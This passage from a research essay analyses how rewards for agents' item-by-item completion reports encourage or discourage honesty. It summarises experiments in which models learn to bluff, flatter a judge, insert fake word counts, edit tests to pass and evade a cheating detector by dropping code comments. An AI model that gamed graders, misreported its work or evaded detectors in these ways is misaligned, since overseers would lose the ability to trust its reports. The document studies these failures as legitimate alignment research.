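where T is task credit, S is the report score and w is a weight that the developer fixes before training. S runs from 0 to 1 and could be 1 minus the mean Brier score. The program that computes T may read the final state of the work, and the log for requirements about the process, but not the report. The program that computes S reads the report and the outcome record. In the export task, with w = 0.5, a report that marks everything as met earns 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, and a correct list earns 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2.

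If the task grader does read the report, an agent can lose task credit by admitting a gap. In the worst case, the judge accepts whatever the agent writes. The "all met" report now gets T = 1 and S = 0.7, and the correct list gets T = 0.7 and S = 1. The correct list earns more only if 0.7 + w > 1 + 0.7w, which means w > 1. The same limit applies whatever share of the requirements the agent met, so with such a judge, a small bonus for accurate reporting would still leave the false report with the higher reward.

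A large bonus can also discourage attempts, because an agent is certain to get a perfect report score on a requirement if it skips it and says so. Suppose an attempt would succeed with probability p, the agent honestly reports p, and the bonus has weight w. The attempt earns p in task credit on average. Its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), so the expected total is p + w[1 − p(1 − p)]. Skipping the requirement and reporting 0 earns w. The attempt is better only if p > wp(1 − p), or w(1 − p) < 1. At w = 2, the agent scores higher on average by skipping anything with less than a 50% chance of success. At w = 1 or below, attempting always scores higher on average. An agent that can test its work before reporting has less reason to skip, since a decisive test lets it report 0 or 1 and get a perfect report score.

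If the task grader accepts the report as true, no weight w is safe. Honest reporting earns a higher reward only when w is above 1, but any w above 1 also rewards the agent for skipping the hardest requirements. Hiding the report from the task grader removes the need for a weight above 1, so the developer can choose one below 1.

The alternative is to reward only the outcome. As Smyth and colleagues point out, training often gives one reward for a whole attempt, and this does not inherently favour overclaiming. If the reward is T, computed without reading the report, an agent gets the same reward for writing "done" as for correctly listing what it completed. Developers also don't have to choose a weight for the report score, and the agent has no reason to skip hard requirements and no report scorer to game. But this reward doesn't encourage admitting a gap, so an agent that already overclaims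 has no reason to stop.

Separate scores do provide that reason, and they let the developer see whether a rising reward comes from better work or better reports. Yang and colleagues also want the feedback to name the disputed claim, the discrepancy and the record used to settle it, which a single number for the whole attempt can't include. Keeping both scores and adding them only at the last step seems the better default where a good outcome record exists. Where the record is poor, the case for using T alone is stronger, because a flawed report score can teach the agent to misreport.

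### When checks miss some failures

The calculations above assume that the outcome record is correct. Suppose the check for R9 tests only a description with a comma, so the record lists R9 as met despite the fault with line breaks. An agent that says the feature is finished gets full marks for R9, and one that admits the fault is scored as underclaiming.

Let the checks catch a share q of unmet requirements. A false "met" earns b if the check misses the fault and nothing if it catches it. An admission earns r only if the check confirms it. For a requirement that the agent knows is unmet, the false claim earns (1 − q)b on average and the admission earns qr. Admitting the gap is therefore better only if

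qr > (1 − q)b.

If the checks catch 30% of failures (q = 0.3), r must exceed about 2.3b. If they catch half, r only has to exceed b, but if they catch 10%, it has to exceed 9b.

A ratio just above the minimum pays only for admissions that the agent is sure of. If the agent thinks there is a probability u that the requirement is unmet, admission is better when

u > b / [q(r + b)].

At q = 0.3 and r = 3b, the agent should mark a requirement as unmet only if it is at least 83% sure the requirement is unmet. For the agent to admit every requirement that is more likely unmet than met, r has to be about 5.7b. At r = 9b, the agent should mark a requirement as unmet even at a 34% chance of failure, which is over-hedging. A developer who doesn't know q can therefore set r too low or too high.

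Adding a penalty of b for each caught false claim lowers the minimum reward for admissions, r, from 2.3b to 1.3b at q = 0.3. Making admissions easier to confirm than lies are to catch may work even better. An agent that admits the fault in R9 can supply the description that triggers it, and a script can try that description. If scripts confirm 90% of such admissions, r only has to exceed 0.7b/0.9, or about 0.78b, even without the penalty and with ordinary checks still catching only 30% of failures.

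*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same asymmetry. It describes training OpenAI models to write a "confession" after finishing a task, and argues that verifying one admitted fault is easier than finding every fault in the work. In its example, a false confession fools the judge half the time, so honesty earns more as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time.

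### Training models to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small language models under rewards like this and recorded which ones became honest. In their code task, a model reads a short Python function with its specification and says whether the function is correct. Half the functions are correct, and half contain one planted change that breaks them. The verdict "buggy" must come with a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and earns r if a program confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. The verdict "correct" always earns b. The researchers had tests that exposed the buggy functions, but left them out of the reward so that each buggy function would represent one with a bug that tests miss.

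Calling a buggy function correct is a bluff that always pays, like a false "met" that no check will catch. Calling it buggy is an admission that pays only with evidence. If the checker accepts a share p of the model's counterexamples, the admission earns pr on average, and honesty should survive when

pr/b > 1.

The formula from the previous section gives the same result if a false claim is never caught and an admission is confirmed with probability p.

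The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose six of eight answers are bluffs and two are attempts at a counterexample, with b = 1 and p = 0.735 (the starting value for one of the code models). At r = 1.25, an attempt scores 0.92 on average and the group averages 0.98, so training reinforces the bluffs. At r = 1.5, an attempt scores 1.10 on average and the group averages 1.03, so training reinforces the attempts. Training switches from reinforcing bluffs to reinforcing attempts at r ≈ 1.36.

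The researchers also tested the threshold on two other tasks. In Datalog, a simple logic language, the model receives facts and rules and has to say whether a statement follows from them. Claiming that the statement follows, without a valid proof, earns b, and showing that it doesn't follow earns r. In the other task, school maths problems, "I don't know" earns a certain reward and an answer earns a reward only if it is right. The table gives the closest values of pr/b at which every run collapsed and at which every run survived. A run collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest response at most 20% of the time where bluffing was possible, and survived if it did so at least 60% of the time. On the maths problems, the honest response is to attempt an answer.

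| Task and model | p before training | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School maths | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

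No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. In the runs at the collapsed ends of these ranges, at most 3% of verdicts were still honest. In the two-step Datalog task, however, the collapsed models could still tell the two kinds of problem apart. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before training and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. It still ranked the two kinds correctly 92% to 99% of the time. They therefore describe the collapse as bluffing.

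### How training moves the threshold

Some runs below 1 recovered because training improved the model's evidence. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. While bluffing earns more reward, the model makes fewer attempts, but the remaining ones improve because the checker rewards only valid attempts. If the success rate passes b/r before the model stops making attempts, the model recovers.

They tested this with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The lottery and the checker gave the same expected reward at the start, but improving at the task did not increase the lottery's reward. On the two-step Datalog task at pr/b = 0.95, all four checker runs became mostly dishonest and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest, while all four lottery runs collapsed. Training with the checker had raised the success rate from 0.77 to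 about 0.87. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five checker runs survived and two were undecided, but every lottery run collapsed.

Chance affects the outcome in this range. At 0.93, only one of two checked runs survived, though the two looked alike for the first 30 training steps. On three-step proofs at 0.92, the researchers predicted before the experiment that each of the three checked runs had at most a 13% chance of winning the race within 160 steps. None won, but they ended 20% to 47% honest, while the lottery runs ended at 0.2% or below.

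The correct functions also affect the result. "Correct" is the right verdict for them, so training reinforces it there, and some of that effect carries over to buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov's fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = s(W_o c)/(W_t b).

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_o and W_t measure how undecided the model still is on correct and buggy functions respectively. c is the reward lost for a wrong verdict on a correct function, and s is how strongly an update on one kind of function moves the verdict on the other. As the model's verdicts on correct functions settle, W_o shrinks and κ falls.

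A run just above the threshold can therefore become less honest before it recovers. On Datalog, runs at 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then returned to between 94% and 98%. On code, where κ started at about 1.1, runs at 1.25 fell almost to zero and were still recovering when training ended. A developer who stopped such a run early could wrongly conclude that the reward had failed.

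Removing the correct functions from the training data prevented the dip in the only run where this was tested. After ten steps, the model identified 92% of buggy functions, compared with 26% when the data included correct ones. But by step 30 it called every correct function buggy, so training on failures alone can teach a model to report faults that don't exist.

### Paying too much for admissions

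Raising r above the threshold is safer only up to a point, because rewards for finding bugs also push the model towards "buggy" on correct functions, where that verdict is wrong. Above a certain ratio pr/b, this push outweighs what the model learns from the correct functions themselves. The researchers predicted from measurements before training that this ceiling would be about 2.15 to 2.2 on code.

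Each code model was trained once on either side of the threshold, at ratios of 2 and 3. At a ratio of 2, the models called 79% and 78% of correct functions correct after 100 steps, close to their starting rates of 80% and 74%. At 3, these rates fell to 13% and 30% within 40 steps and recovered only to 45% and 52% by step 100, so both models still called about half of the correct functions buggy. They also identified 93% and 87% of the buggy functions, so a test that measured only admitted faults would have given them high scores.

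On code, the ceiling was only just above the ratio at which honesty rises from the start, about 2.1, so almost no ratio avoids both problems. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward for honest verdicts and lowering the ratio once the model's success rate has risen. On three-step Datalog, they first trained a model with a reward only for verified answers. It then stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio where the untrained model had fallen to between 4% and 15%. They haven't tried this schedule on code.

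These experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for 30 to 200 steps, with only one run per setting on code. The threshold also depends on the algorithm. Standard GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, but the researchers left out this division. They calculate that restoring it would move the threshold on one Datalog model to r = b.

### From single verdicts to checklists

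Each of these models gave one verdict per prompt, so applying the results to checklists is an inference, but some of the mechanism probably carries over. Seven of the ten requirements in the export task are met, and rewarding "met" on those could also make the agent more likely to claim that R10 is met, much as the correct functions encouraged bluffing. It therefore makes sense to track false "met" and false "unmet" statuses separately throughout training and not to stop at the first drop in honesty.

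If the agent gets one reward for the whole checklist, training would discourage an accurate admission about R10 whenever mistakes elsewhere put the report's score below the group's average. Scoring each line separately would avoid this, but it requires a training method that can assign rewards to parts of an answer. A checklist may help, though, because the agent sees all ten requirements together and has to treat them differently. Results from single verdicts don't show which effect is larger.

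If "not checked" always earns v and a correct "met" or "unmet" earns 1, "not checked" has the same role as "I don't know" in the maths task. An agent that gets 70% of its statuses right has a ratio of 0.7/0.8 ≈ 0.88 when v = 0.8. On the maths problems, both runs at a ratio of 0.78 collapsed into saying "I don't know", while the run at 0.94 kept giving answers. An agent might likewise learn to write "not checked" on every line, including those it could easily settle. Keeping v well below the agent's usual accuracy should reduce that risk.

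### Learning to please the scorer

Besides exploiting gaps in the checks, a model can learn to exploit a judge's preference for confident language, because training reinforces whatever wording raises the score. The Qwen Team observed this when training a model to simulate an agent's environment (*Qwen-AgentWorld*, 2026). Given an action such as a shell command, the model predicted what the terminal or app would show next. A judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. The model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat terms from the judge's instructions, which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate.

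The simulator was not reporting on its own work, but self-praise would fit even more naturally in a closing message. The Qwen Team made three changes that would also suit a report scorer. They combined the judge's score with coded checks that wording could not influence, at a ratio of nine to one. They required the judge to use exact matching for content that had a definite right answer, so praise there earned nothing. They also showed the judge only the prediction and not the model's reasoning, where it might have praised itself.

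Some judges are harder to sway. Yang and colleagues cite tests in which a fixed persuasive answer with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. But they also cite SALMON, an assistant that learned to end its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, until its developers added a rule against judging its own performance.

Barak and colleagues deliberately used a weak judge to train both a model's answers and its confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. As training went on, the judge got worse at detecting failures in the answers, but its accuracy on the confessions rose to nearly 100%, because admitting a wrong count was easy and so was checking it. This suggests that an honest admission can be easier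 to learn than a convincing lie, though sentence lengths are much easier to recheck than a claim about 50,000 expenses.

### Training against a detector

A developer might penalise every claim that a detector flags as unfaithful, instead of comparing statuses with an outcome record. Yang and colleagues warn that optimising against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. Training against their own FaithDetector would favour the kinds of unfaithful claim that it misses. For example, an agent might replace "exports handle awkward descriptions" with "exports should be more robust", which is harder to refute but equally misleading. A checklist with fixed statuses leaves less room for such vague rewording.

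Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) observed such evasion in code in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems that it could pass by cheating, for example by editing the tests, and told it to pass "by any means necessary". One version of the reward subtracted a penalty based on a detector that used word frequencies in the files. At first, the detector scored a cheating solution higher than an honest one 96% of the time, but after 240 steps it did so 14% of the time. By then the model had largely stopped writing comments, 339 of its 344 cheating solutions scored below the detector's midpoint, and cheating was back to 46% of the passing training solutions. The model did not evade a detector based on the code's structure and values in the same number of steps, so evasion depends a good deal on what the detector measures.

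The same study compared two penalties based on the model's internal states. HackTrace uses the states that the model computes while writing its code. For the alternative, which they call a self-report probe, the researchers show the model its finished files, ask "Did you respond truthfully?", insert the answer "Yes" and read the states at that point. Because the model does not choose the answer, the experiment tests whether internal states can help penalise cheating, not whether training on reports makes them accurate.

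The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times the detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. The table shows results on held-out problems for the setting in which the researchers tried the widest range of λ values. Without a penalty, 81.6% of passing solutions cheated and 8.2% of attempts passed honestly.

| Penalty weight λ | Cheating among passes, HackTrace | Cheating among passes, self-report probe | Honest passes, HackTrace | Honest passes, self-report probe |
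|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

At λ = 10, the difference between these two penalties was not statistically significant. At λ = 1, it grew with longer training, and after about 300 steps none of the passes under HackTrace were cheats, compared with 50.9% under the probe. At λ = 0.5, HackTrace stayed worse. The weight probably matters more than the choice of detector. With λ at 1 or below, a passing cheat earns at least zero even if the detector is certain, while an honest failure earns about zero. Likewise, the penalty for a false "met" has to exceed whatever the false claim gains elsewhere in the reward.

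### Experiments that train on reports

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that rewards an agent for item-by-item reports scored against an independent outcome record. The closest result is Barak and colleagues' work on confessions. In each confession, the model lists the objectives a good answer should have met, reports whether its answer met them, and notes any uncertainties. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward it earned on the task, even if it admits to cheating.

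They tested the trained model on several kinds of misbehaviour that differed from its training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name an objective it had failed because of that behaviour. When it hadn't misbehaved, training changed little, since even the untrained model rarely admitted to things it hadn't done. On a test for deliberate underperformance, confessions seemed to get worse after training. Most of these cases were borderline, because the model admitted to wrong answers but didn't explain that it gave them to avoid a consequence.

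Confessions differ from the checklists described here in two ways. First, the judge works without ground-truth labels, so models can be trained on confessions in any task, but the score depends on what the judge can tell from the evidence it sees. Second, the model writes the list of objectives itself, so it can leave one out. The researchers acknowledge that a model may confess honestly only in response to the questions people think to ask. They also found that failures to confess are more common when a model is confused than when it misbehaves on purpose. The agent's claim about R9 is an error made in confusion, and an outcome record would at least lower the agent's score for it.

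Bottman and Oblomkov cite Damani and colleagues, who add a Brier score for the model's stated confidence to the reward for a correct answer. This is the T + wS reward for a task with one requirement, so their work doesn't show whether a model would learn to tell R8 from R7 on the same task.

### A test of item-by-item training

A direct experiment would start with several hundred tasks that have fixed lists of requirements and coded checks. Each requirement needs two checks, an incomplete one used to compute the reward and a stricter one never used in training. The developer can then set q in advance, for example by weakening the training checks until they catch 30% of known faults. Five copies of the same model would train under different rewards.

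| Training reward | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Task credit, with the report hidden from the grader | Whether reports change when nothing rewards them |
| Task credit from a judge that reads the closing message | Whether current practice encourages overclaims |
| Task credit plus 0.5 times the report score | Whether item-by-item scoring improves reports |
| Task credit plus 2 times the report score | Whether agents start to skip hard requirements |
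| As with 0.5, but scored against the record of another attempt at a similar task | Whether any gain comes from practice with checklists |

The last reward serves the same purpose as Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery. Scoring against the wrong record rewards an agent for listing every requirement and knowing how often such requirements are met, but not for knowing which ones it met this time.

The evaluator would use the stricter checks to count overclaims, underclaims and missing lines separately, and would also record task credit. If overclaims fell under the training checks but not under the stricter ones, the agent would have learned what the training checks miss. If underclaims rose, the reward for admissions would be too high.

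Better work would also make reports look better, so each trained model should report on both its own work and the same set of finished work saved before training. Its own work is needed because an agent may know things about it that a log doesn't show. Barak and colleagues list this as an open question for confessions.

The evaluator would need about 390 incomplete runs for each reward to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in misleading reports from 50% to 40% of incomplete runs. Each reward also needs several training runs, because Bottman and Oblomkov's runs near the threshold ended differently with the same settings. Yang and colleagues propose testing Tang and colleagues' suggestion about current rewards by training agents on feedback about individual claims while keeping the task conditions fixed. Comparing the first two rewards in the design above would also test that suggestion.
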